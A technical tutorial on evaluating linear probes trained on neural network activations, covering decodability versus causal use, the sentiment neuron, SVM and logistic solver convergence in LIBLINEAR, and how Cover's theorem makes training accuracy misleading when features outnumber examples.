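# Evaluating linear probes when the aim is to interpret a neural network

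## What is a linear probe, and how does interpreting with one differ from predicting with one?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a vector from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of its entries, and applies a simple nonlinear function to those sums. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on these activations to predict a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a review or the tense of a verb. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. The probe's features are the entries of the activation.

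Some researchers build a probe because they want a detector that takes little compute. Others want to learn how the network represents a property, and use the probe's predictions only as a means to that. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so people can easily mistake a good detector for a finding about the network.

One example is the sentiment classifier in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers first trained a recurrent language model, a network that reads text one byte at a time and updates a running state, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte. The network has one layer of 4,096 units, so after reading a text it holds 4,096 numbers, which OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes as a feature vector for that text. They then trained a linear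 classifier on these vectors to tell favourable texts from unfavourable ones. It correctly classified 91.8% of the test sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled sentences from film reviews.

### The probe and its training

Write h for the activation. The probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and a single number b, the bias. It computes a score

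s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

and predicts "positive" if s is above zero. (If the property is a quantity, such as a star rating, the score itself is the prediction.) Scaled to length one, w is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations. A step along w raises the score faster than a step of the same size in any other direction, and a step at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

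Training looks for the w and b that make a loss small on labelled examples. With the label y coded as +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, the three common losses are

- squared error: (y − s)²
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−ys))
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − ys)

For a positive text they come out as follows.

| Score | Squared error | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (right, by a wide margin) | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
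| 0.5 (right, narrowly) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| −1 (wrong) | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |

For a label of 1, squared error penalises a correct score of 3 as heavily as an incorrect score of −1, which suits regression better than classification. The logistic loss shrinks as ys grows but never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence on the weights. The hinge loss is zero once ys reaches 1, and beyond that point the example no longer affects the weights. A linear support vector machine (SVM) combines the hinge loss with a penalty on the weights.

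Regularisation adds that penalty to the average loss, so training minimises the average loss plus λ(w₁² + … + w₄₀₉₆²). A larger λ holds the weights closer to zero. Much software puts a constant C in front of the loss instead, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. This penalty on squared weights is called L2. The L1 penalty uses the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. Radford and colleagues chose L1 because it worked better with very few labelled examples. This led to their best-known result, that the trained classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units and that one of them, the "sentiment neuron", tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that one unit gave 92.30% accuracy on IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096.

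The choice of penalty therefore affects which weights are large, and anyone interpreting the weights has to take it into account. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make this point about classifiers fitted to brain recordings, where the fitting procedure may select one of two equally informative measurements and drop the other.

Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the examples used to set the probe's weights, and held-out accuracy is the share on examples the researcher kept aside. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, they used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for choosing settings such as the penalty, and 20% for the final test. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples even when the activations contain nothing relevant,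 so only held-out accuracy counts as evidence that the activations contain relevant information. A property is decodable if a given kind of probe predicts it from the activations better than chance on held-out data.

The choice of held-out data also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that if a classifier can separate new recordings of the same cat and dog pictures, this shows only that the pictures differ somehow. To support a claim about cats and dogs, the classifier must work on pictures of other cats and dogs. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to include near-copies of the training sentences in the test set.

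### Where probes came from

Researchers in language processing were training classifiers on word vectors by 2015. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network and compared the classifiers to thermometers. Each probe had one weight vector and one bias per image class, and they trained it with cross-entropy, the many-class form of the logistic loss.

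On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel down to one number, which left 256 features in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The growing number of features could therefore explain some of the improvement, but not all of it, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks with the same number of features.

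Inception v3, another image classifier, had some layers that were too wide to probe in full, including one with 426,320 features. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 features and again found that the error fell with depth almost without exception. They concede that the sampling favours narrower layers, because those layers lose a smaller share of their features.

There are two reasons to use linear classifiers as probes. First, the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. A linear probe measures how separable the classes are at each of those layers. Second, training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error reflects the features rather than an unlucky run of the optimiser.

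The error falls even though a later layer can't contain more information about the image than the pixels did, because the probe measures whether the information is in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This also makes linear probes attractive for interpretation. A unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum too, so in principle it could extract whatever a linear probe can, but the probe doesn't show whether any unit does.

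Many studies followed, most of them on language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveyed these early studies. Researchers had taken high scores as a sign that a representation had good "quality", or that information in it was "readable" or "extractable", often without defining these terms. Many had taken low scores to mean that the property was absent. Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a score shows that activations correlate with labels but does not show whether the network's own predictions depend on the property.

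### Judging a predictor, judging an interpretation

Neuroscientists ran into this difficulty early. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, illustrate it with a 2006 contest in Pittsburgh, where teams had to predict from brain scans how people perceived segments of a film. The winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain. Many of the measurements their classifier relied on came from the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and from other regions typical of physiological noise, so it may have been picking up head motion. Hebart and Baker say that a predictor should use such a signal if it is present in all the relevant data, but the signal is a confound when the aim is to study the brain. Modest accuracy is enough for an interpretive study, as long as the result is reliably above chance and confounds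 can't explain it.

A shop that uses the sentiment probe to sort incoming reviews cares about the errors it will make on the reviews customers send. Benchmark accuracy is a guide to this only to the extent that the benchmark resembles those reviews. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank, the accuracy of a probe trained on the network's final state dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. A probe trained on the average of the network's state over the whole text scored lower on the unaltered sentences (88.03%) but scored 89.13% with the extra word. A shop whose customers like to end on a stock phrase should pick the averaged version, and it can make that choice without knowing how the network represents sentiment.

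A researcher who wants to interpret the network can use the same probe as evidence for one of three claims, in rising order of strength:

- Sentiment is decodable from this layer. Held-out accuracy above chance supports this, with controls to check that the probe did not simply learn the task by itself.
- The model encodes sentiment along this direction. If the sentiment of a text changes and everything else stays the same, the activation moves along w.
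- The model uses it. If the activation changes along w, the network's output changes in the way a change of sentiment should change it.

Testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds requires experiments that change the network's activations as it runs. Ablation removes a direction or subspace from the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to them. An interchange intervention replaces the activation's component along a direction with the component from another input, for example by giving a favourable review the component from an unfavourable one.

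People often infer one of the stronger claims from decodability without any such experiment. Brain imaging researchers commonly assume that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the activity represents that information. *Decoding the Brain* calls this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false.

A probe can predict sentiment accurately without its weight vector being the direction along which the model encodes sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest trained the sentiment classifier on the Treebank once with all 4,096 features, for 91.76% accuracy, and once without the sentiment neuron, for 91.87%. The shop could use either. But the weight vector of the probe trained without the neuron in effect has a zero in that position. The neuron on its own predicts Treebank labels with 88.52% accuracy, so its value clearly differs between positive and negative sentences. The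 direction in which sentiment moves the activation must therefore have a nonzero component there, which this probe's weight vector lacks.

There is also evidence that the network uses the neuron. Radford and colleagues held it at a fixed positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews had the matching sentiment. They print samples rather than a count, and some of the negative reviews contain positive sentences. Suppose the rest of the network takes sentiment only from this neuron. Ablating the other probe's direction would then leave the neuron's value unchanged, so the sentiment of the generated text would not change. That probe, with 91.87% held-out accuracy, would have passed the test for a predictor and shown that sentiment is decodable, but both stronger claims about its direction would be false.

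Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone, so information about sentiment is spread widely over the layer. They conclude that the neuron isn't necessary for good classification. This is consistent with the evidence from the generated reviews, because they removed the neuron from the classifier's features and not from the running network. Their result therefore doesn't show which of these units the network relies on when it generates text.

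Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept, and confirming those hypotheses with interventions or other methods. That seems right for claims that the network uses a property. It would be too strict for claims that a property is decodable, because held-out accuracy is direct evidence of that and no intervention is needed.

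In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on more recent language models. They compared the direction of a logistic probe with one learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises the effect of interchange interventions instead of decoding accuracy. The logistic direction was slightly better at classifying positive and negative words in GPT2-small, with 89% accuracy against 86%. They tested interchange interventions on Treebank phrases in a larger model, pythia-1.4b. Swapping the component along the logistic direction flipped the model's sentiment prediction in 16.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for the DAS direction and 0.6% for a random direction. DAS has an advantage in this test because it is trained to optimise the effect of such swaps, although it was trained on simple templates,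 not Treebank phrases. The accuracy and intervention results also come from different models. Still, the logistic direction affected the output far more than a random one did, and ranking the two learned directions by decoding accuracy alone would have put the less effective one first.

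## Why does training a linear SVM or a logistic probe fail to converge?

A solver for a linear probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it can stop before it converges. Software caps the number of steps, and a run that reaches the cap returns its current weights, usually with a warning. For example, LinearSVC, a class in the Python library scikit-learn that uses the LIBLINEAR solver package, makes at most 1,000 passes over the training data by default.

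Training can fail to converge because the solver approaches the best weight vector very slowly. This happens when the activations have a large constant offset, or features on very different scales, and the penalty on the weights is weak. More passes eventually fix this. They don't help when a logistic probe is trained on linearly separable classes without a penalty on the weights, because then no best weight vector exists.

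### The primal and the dual problem

A linear SVM without a bias term looks for the weight vector w that minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the activation for training example i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. C multiplies the sum of the losses rather than their average, so each added example weakens the penalty relative to the loss. With N examples, this is equivalent to minimizing the average loss plus λ‖w‖², where λ = 1/(2CN).

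This is the primal problem, and it has one unknown per feature. The dual problem leads to the same w but has one unknown, αᵢ, per training example. To derive it, note that C times the hinge loss of example i equals the largest value that αᵢ(1 − yᵢ w·hᵢ) can take when αᵢ lies between 0 and C. If the bracket is positive, that value occurs at αᵢ = C, and if it is negative, at αᵢ = 0. With the loss rewritten this way, the minimum over w for any fixed set of coefficients is at

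w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ hᵢ

Substituting this back in and flipping the sign gives the dual: minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ hᵢ·hⱼ

The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training activations, where αᵢ is the influence of example i. αᵢ ends up at 0 for examples the probe classifies correctly and outside the margin, and at C for examples it misclassifies or classifies correctly but inside the margin. Each entry of the matrix Q measures how two examples interact, and is large and negative when they have similar activations but opposite labels.

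### Dual coordinate descent

LIBLINEAR uses the method from *A Dual Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale Linear SVM* (Hsieh, Chang and colleagues, 2008), which solves the dual by changing one coefficient at a time. All coefficients start at zero, so w does too. The solver then goes through the examples and does the following for each one:

1. Compute G = yᵢ w·hᵢ − 1, the amount by which the example's score, multiplied by its label, exceeds 1.
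2. Replace αᵢ by αᵢ − G/Qᵢᵢ, where Qᵢᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖². If the result is below 0, set it to 0, and if it is above C, set it to C.
3. Add (new αᵢ − old αᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ to w.

Unless the clipping in step 2 intervenes, the update brings yᵢ w·hᵢ to exactly 1. It ignores what this does to the other examples. The solver never has to store Q, because it keeps w up to date and gets G from a single dot product. Hsieh and colleagues also shuffle the examples before each pass, which they found much faster than a fixed order. (The makers of LIBLINEAR trace slow convergence on Windows to this step. The random number generator there returns nothing above 32,767, which is too small a range to shuffle a large data set properly.)

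The stopping rule uses the values of G from one pass, counting G as zero where αᵢ is already at a limit and the update would push it past that limit. M is the largest of the remaining values and m is the smallest. Originally, the solver stopped when M − m fell below a tolerance ε. In October 2020, Hsieh and colleagues added a note that this isn't safe, because M and m can be close to each other but both far from zero. The solver now also requires |M| and |m| to be at most ε.

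"A Dual Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale Linear SVM" proves that each pass over the data eventually shrinks the gap between the current and optimal dual objective by at least a constant factor. That factor may be extremely close to 1, so convergence may still be slow. The method was fast in the paper's own tests. On news20, a collection of 19,996 news documents, it came within 1% of the optimal primal objective in 0.5 seconds, while an older solver, SVMperf, took 20 seconds. But six of the seven data sets came from document classification, where most features are zero for any one document (news20 has 1.36 million features and about 455 nonzero ones per document). A language model's activations are dense and need not be centred near zero, so these timings may not carry over to probes.

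### Two points that take thousands of passes

Suppose we train a linear SVM with no bias term and C of at least 1 on two examples, (100, 1) with label + and (100, −1) with label −. The first feature is a constant offset that carries no information, and the second determines the label. The solution is w = (0, 1), with both dual coefficients equal to ½.

The first update, on the positive point, sets α₁ to 1/10,001 and w to about (0.01, 0.0001). This gives the positive point a score of 1 and the negative point almost the same score, because the two activations are nearly identical. The second update corrects the negative point's score by moving w to about (−0.01, 0.0003), which gives both points a score close to −1. Each correction undoes nearly all of the previous one, leaving only a tiny gain in the second weight.

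| Passes | w | Score of the + point | Score of the − point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (−0.0100, 0.0003) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 100 | (−0.0096, 0.039) | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | (−0.0067, 0.330) | −0.34 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | (−0.0045, 0.551) | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | (−0.0002, 0.982) | 0.96 | −1.00 |

After 1,000 passes the probe still misclassifies one of its two training points. It gets both right only after about 1,730.

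The solver converges slowly because the eigenvalues of Q are so far apart. Q has 10,001 on the diagonal and −9,999 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 20,000, and the dual objective curves 10,000 times as sharply in one direction as in the other. The curvature is lowest in the direction in which α₁ and α₂ grow together, but the solver can change only one of them at a time. Each change also moves it in the sharply curved direction, so its steps are very short. Each update multiplies the remaining error by 9,999/10,001, so a pass of two updates shrinks it by about 0.04%.

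The example also shows why the 2020 correction to the stopping rule matters. On the second pass, G is −1.9994 for the positive point and −1.9990 for the negative one. These values differ by 0.0004, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the solver would stop there under the original rule and report success, with w pointing almost straight along the offset. Under the corrected rule, it runs for about 7,500 passes.

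Subtracting the mean activation, (100, 0), from both points gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first update then sets α₁ to 1 and w to (0, 1). The negative point needs no correction, so training has converged.

Adding a bias term does not have the same effect. LIBLINEAR adds it by appending a constant feature to every example. If that constant is 1, the eigenvalues of Q become 2 and 20,002, and the run is as slow as before.

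### Large C and unscaled data

According to the LIBLINEAR FAQ, users who reach the iteration cap have "very likely" set a large C or not scaled their data. The coefficients can't exceed C, so they don't have to move as far when C is small. With C = 0.01 in the two-point example, both coefficients reach that limit after about 50 passes, and the run ends with w = (0, 0.02). This vector is much shorter than (0, 1), but it has the same direction and classifies both points correctly.

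LIBLINEAR uses the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys)², by default. In the dual of this loss, the coefficients have no upper limit and every diagonal entry of Q grows by 1/(2C). With C = 0.001, the eigenvalues of 2 and 20,000 become 502 and 20,500, and the error then shrinks by about 9% a pass. At C = 1, the addition is only 0.5 and makes little difference. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that this extra term is why their method converged faster with the squared loss. They also report that every solver they tried slowed down at large C, while accuracy stopped improving beyond a modest C, and they advise starting with a small value.

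Lin's *Release Note of LIBLINEAR 2.42* measures how stopping before convergence affects logistic regression, which LIBLINEAR can also solve by dual coordinate descent. Lin compared this method with a Newton solver, which works on the primal problem and uses second derivatives to take steps of suitable length in both steep and shallow directions. To provoke slow convergence, most of the runs used a C 100 times larger than the one with the best cross-validation accuracy. The results on german.numer, a small set of credit records, were as follows:

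| Features | C | Passes of the dual solver | Its accuracy | Newton's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unscaled | 100 × best | 1,000 (the cap) | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| scaled | 100 × best | 829 to 842 | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| scaled | best | 13 to 17 | 77.0% | 77.0% |

The Newton solver needed four iterations on the unscaled data. Each iteration takes more computation than a pass of coordinate descent, but the whole cross-validation took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.77 seconds for coordinate descent.

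Scaling the data does not always make training converge. In the same comparison, training also reached 1,000 passes on the scaled versions of two medical data sets, one on breast cancer and one on diabetes.

LIBLINEAR 2.42 therefore stops coordinate descent after 300 passes and switches to the Newton solver, starting from the current weights. Lin chose 300 because runs that hadn't finished by then generally hadn't finished by 500 either. In a trial with the limit at 500, three to five Newton iterations raised accuracy on german.numer to 76.6%. On two much larger data sets, kdda and kddb, the Newton solver ran no iterations because the weights already met its stopping rule. A warning that coordinate descent reached its limit can therefore be a false alarm caused by a strict tolerance.

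LIBLINEAR's primal Newton solver supports logistic regression and the squared hinge loss but not the plain hinge loss, so someone who wants the plain hinge loss has to adjust the data or C instead. In scikit-learn, setting `dual=False` in LinearSVC selects the primal solver, again only for the squared hinge loss.

### Do activations look like the two points?

The slow direction in the example came from the offset, and this holds more generally. The nonzero eigenvalues of Q are the same as those of N(S + μμᵀ), where μ is the mean activation and S is the covariance matrix of the features, so they don't depend on the labels. A large mean adds one eigenvalue of roughly N‖μ‖², even if the mean has little to do with the classes. Features with very different variances also spread out the eigenvalues, through S. A feature with 100 times the standard deviation of another contributes 10,000 times the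 curvature.

Large offsets do occur in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) describes an extreme form, in which a handful of entries were as much as 100,000 times larger than the rest and stayed nearly constant whatever the input. These entries occur at a few fixed features and at particular tokens, such as the first one in the text, so their effect on a probe depends on which tokens it is trained on. If it is trained only on the last word of each sentence, its data may contain none of them. If every example comes from a position with the large value, subtracting the mean removes the offset. If the examples come from many positions and only some have the large value, the feature has an enormous variance and needs scaling as well.

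In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that take both images and text, using pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. The variances of individual features differed substantially from layer to layer, and the researchers were concerned that poor conditioning at some layers could make the comparison between layers unreliable. They therefore standardised the activations, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This precaution doesn't show how many steps the solver would have needed on the raw activations, but the concern is a serious one when plotting probe accuracy by layer. If the solver gets less far on some layers than on others in the same number of steps, the curve partly reflects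 how close the solver came to converging at each layer.

### Separable classes and the logistic loss

Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss never reaches zero. If a weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, then 2w does too, with a lower loss, and 3w lowers it further, so the loss keeps approaching zero as the weights grow. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give this as the reason to put a penalty on logistic probes for language models, whose activations are often nearly separable when labelled examples are few.

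With one feature it is possible to follow the growth exactly. Put a positive example at 1 and a negative one at −1, and count half of the summed loss, which is log(1 + e^(−w)). Under gradient descent in very small steps, w grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w), where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Starting from zero, the solution satisfies

w + e^w = t + 1

so for large t the weight is close to log t. It is 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. Every further factor of ten in training time adds another 2.3. No number of iterations is enough, although a solver may well stop and report convergence when the gradient has become smaller than its tolerance. The length of the weight vector then depends on that tolerance and says nothing about the network.

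For interpretation, the direction of the weight vector matters more than its length, and the direction can change only if there are at least two features. Suppose the positive example is (1, 0) and the negative one is (0, −3). An SVM with a large C would find the maximum-margin direction, which is that of (1, ⅓). Gradient descent on the summed logistic loss again has an exact solution, in which the two weights grow separately.

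| Time t | w | Angle to the maximum-margin direction | Training accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| just after the start | proportional to (1, 3) | 53° | 100% |
| 10 | (2.18, 1.49) | 16° | 100% |
| 100 | (4.57, 2.27) | 7.9° | 100% |
| 10,000 | (9.21, 3.80) | 4.0° | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 5.34) | 2.7° | 100% |

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that, on linearly separable data with a small enough step size and no penalty, the weight vector after t steps grows like log t times the maximum-margin SVM's solution. Its direction approaches the SVM's, but the difference shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. An unpenalised logistic probe therefore has a well-defined direction in the limit, but a researcher who stops at 100 steps, at 10,000 steps or at some tolerance gets a different direction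 each time.

If training accuracy is 100% and ‖w‖ keeps growing by a similar amount each time the number of steps increases tenfold, the loss has no minimum and the probe needs a penalty. If the loss already includes an L2 penalty, a minimum exists and the optimizer is approaching it slowly.

### When an unfinished fit matters

Failure to converge often doesn't matter for prediction. In Lin's comparison at the excessive C, the dual solver reached the cap of 1,000 passes in every fold on 17 data sets. On 12 of those, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the Newton solver's, and on four of the 12 it was slightly higher. On german.numer, however, it lost five points, so someone who needs a detector has to check that further training doesn't improve held-out accuracy before ignoring the convergence warning.

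If training has not converged, high accuracy is not enough to justify interpreting the weight vector. In the example with the logistic loss, training accuracy is perfect from the first step, but the direction then turns by 50 degrees. Ablating or steering along the direction at t = 10 would change the network's activations differently from doing so at t = 10,000, even though the two probes have the same training accuracy.

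A probe can also have low accuracy when its direction is nearly right. After 1,000 passes on the two points with the offset, w is only 1.2 degrees away from the correct direction, but the probe still gets half of its training data wrong because a small error along the offset changes every score by the same large amount. So a researcher can't conclude from low accuracy that the layer lacks the information, or from high accuracy that the direction has settled.

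### Getting a probe to converge

Centring and scaling the features should come first, using means and standard deviations from the training examples only. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this does not affect whether the classes are linearly separable, as long as the probe has a bias. The penalty then applies to the weights on the scaled features, so the researcher must convert the weight vector back to the original scale before using it as a direction in activation space.

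Making every activation the same length is a different operation. The makers of LIBLINEAR recommend it for documents, but it leaves an offset in place. In the two-point example it divides both eigenvalues by 10,001, and their ratio stays at 10,000. (At C = 1 the run would nonetheless finish in one pass, because shrinking the activations this much has the same effect as cutting C to 1/10,001.)

Centring also helps prevent a bad decision boundary that can occur even when the solver converges. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008) explain in *LIBLINEAR* that the package leaves out the bias by default, and that when the user asks for one, the weight on the constant feature is normally penalised like any other weight. For example, if a single feature has a positive example at 101 and a negative one at 99, the natural boundary at 100 needs w = 1 and a bias of −100, and the penalty on that bias is 5,000.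 With the hinge loss and C = 1, the exact optimum is w ≈ 0.010 and b ≈ −0.020, which classifies the negative example as positive. After centring, the examples are at 1 and −1, and the optimum is w = 1 and b = 0.

Since version 2.40, some of LIBLINEAR's solvers can leave the bias out of the penalty. In scikit-learn, LinearSVC's `intercept_scaling` setting increases the constant feature instead. This weakens the penalty on the bias, but the larger constant adds another offset to the data, which makes Q worse conditioned.

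A stronger penalty speeds up most solvers and guarantees a finite solution for the logistic loss, but it is easy to make the penalty too strong. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a study mainly of ablation, describes its probe settings in unusual detail. Jiang trained logistic probes on standardised activations, with an L2 penalty at C = 1 and a limit of 10,000 iterations. Jiang recorded the number of iterations for every fit and counted a model-and-task combination as failed if the probe for any layer did not converge.

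The value of C came from trials on the hardest case, with 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. Lowering C to 0.1 reduced accuracy and didn't fix convergence. Lowering it to 1/64,000, or 1 divided by the number of examples, reduced accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. Here C = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.000008, and C = 1/64,000 to a λ of 0.5, which may look moderate to someone used to writing the loss as an average. Anyone who saw only the 0.418 could conclude that the layer hardly represents the property linearly, when the penalty kept the probe from reading it.

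Penalty strength also affects which direction the probe finds, even when every fit converges, so a report that a probe "converged" is incomplete without the value of C. If C is small enough, every αᵢ in the hinge-loss SVM equals its upper limit, C, and w = C Σᵢ yᵢ hᵢ. With equally many examples in each class, this is the direction of the mean-difference probe, the mean activation of one class minus that of the other. On separable data, a large C gives the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

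The usual compromise is to choose the penalty on validation data. Gao and colleagues did this for each layer of six language models on six data sets, and compared the result with a fixed penalty equivalent to C = 1 on the training split. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points over the layers. It also made the probe directions more stable when they refitted the probes 20 times, each time after dropping a random 20% of the examples. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring sign, had a median across settings of 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. This variation in direction comes from the choice of examples, not from unfinished optimisation, but if two solvers disagree as much on identical data, the optimisation is adding as much uncertainty as dropping a random fifth of the examples.

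The most direct way to check whether a probe's direction has converged is to compare solvers. With an L2 penalty on the weights, the SVM and the logistic probe each have exactly one optimal w, so a dual solver and a Newton solver that minimise the same objective must reach the same vector. If the cosine similarity between their results is noticeably below 1, at least one of them hasn't converged. This check requires identical objectives, and LIBLINEAR and LIBSVM can give different answers for what looks like the same linear SVM because LIBSVM includes an unpenalised bias and LIBLINEAR uses the squared hinge loss by default. If only one solver is available, the researcher can tighten the tolerance by a factor of ten, run it again and measure the angle between the two weight vectors.

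## Why is accuracy misleading when there are more features than examples?

If a layer has more features than there are training examples, some hyperplane separates the examples almost regardless of how they are labelled. A fully converged probe can therefore have perfect training accuracy even if the layer doesn't represent the property. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, but with so few examples it can be low even when the activations clearly represent the property.

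### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can separate

Four points in a plane can be labelled positive or negative in 16 ways. If no three of the points lie on a line, a straight line can separate the positive points from the negative ones in 14 of these labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that make one pair of diagonally opposite corners positive and the other pair negative.

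A theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives this count for any number of points and dimensions. A linear probe on d features has k = d + 1 adjustable numbers, the weights and the bias. Of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points, the number that a hyperplane can separate is

L(n, k) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose k−1)]

The points must be in general position, meaning no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. For four points in a plane, n = 4 and k = 3, so L = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

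The proof in Orhan's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (2014) adds one point at a time. A line can separate all 8 labellings of three points. For 6 of these, the separating line can pass exactly through the fourth point, so a tiny shift can put that point on either side. For the other 2, the fourth point can have only one label, so four points have 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 separable labellings. In general, L(n+1, k) = L(n, k) + L(n, k−1), because forcing the boundary through a given point removes one adjustable number.

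The result holds for any arrangement of points in general position. Cover and Efron's *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967) traces it to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli.

For a layer with 4,096 features, k is 4,097 and the formula gives the following.

| Training examples | Share of labellings that are separable |
| --- | --- |
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
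| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the capacity of a linear classifier as two random patterns per adjustable weight. If a researcher takes 4,000 activations from a layer with more than 4,000 features and labels them by tossing a coin, a linear probe can classify all of them correctly. Perfect training accuracy on 4,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the property being probed.

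Real activations aren't always in general position. Two identical activations with opposite labels can't be separated. If the activations vary along only 500 directions, the capacity is about 1,000 examples, however wide the layer is. To check how often real training sets are separable, Gao and colleagues fitted linear SVMs with C as high as 100 million on six data sets and 28 layers. The SVM reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number may be higher, because some runs ended with convergence warnings and may have missed a separating hyperplane.

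Cover called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training set puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. In the example above, the fourth point is ambiguous for 6 of the 8 labellings of the first three. In general, this share is L(n, k−1)/L(n, k). For a wide layer, it is close to 1 up to two examples per weight and about 1/(r−1) when the number of examples per weight, r, is greater than two. At five examples per weight, about a quarter of new points are still ambiguous.

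This calculation treats all separable labellings as equally likely. Cover notes that it leaves out two things that help in practice, which are that members of a real category tend to lie close together and that training tends to place the boundary midway between the classes. Still, when examples are scarce, the training data do not determine most predictions, which depend on how the solver chooses among the separating hyperplanes.

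### What the SVM chooses

On separable data, a linear SVM with a large C picks the shortest w for which every training example satisfies yᵢ w·hᵢ ≥ 1. The examples with yᵢ w·hᵢ equal to 1 are the support vectors. With least squares, when there are more features than examples, many weight vectors give every example a score of exactly +1 or −1, and the usual convention is to take the shortest.

The support vector machine and least squares solutions are identical if every training example is a support vector. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) gives a test for this. The test leaves out each example in turn, fits least squares to the others, and multiplies the omitted example's score by its label. Every example is a support vector exactly when all these products are below 1, meaning that no example reaches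 the required margin without being fitted.

Suppose the features are independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, unrelated to the labels. Each of the n products then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such values is typically √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so all of them stay below 1 when

d > 2n ln n

Having more features than examples is therefore not enough to make the SVM and least squares coincide. With 4,096 features, they coincide up to about 350 examples, and with 1,000 examples, they need about 13,800 features to coincide. Ardeshir and colleagues proved this threshold for normally distributed features. They then ran 400 trials per setting with six distributions and up to 1,000 features, and found the same threshold for each distribution.

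Activations have correlated features of unequal variance, which makes the coincidence rarer. The known guarantee for unequal variances replaces d with the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If one direction carries a tenth of a layer's variance, this figure is at most 10, and the guarantee does not apply to a probe trained on hundreds of examples. A researcher can check whether the coincidence holds by counting the support vectors.

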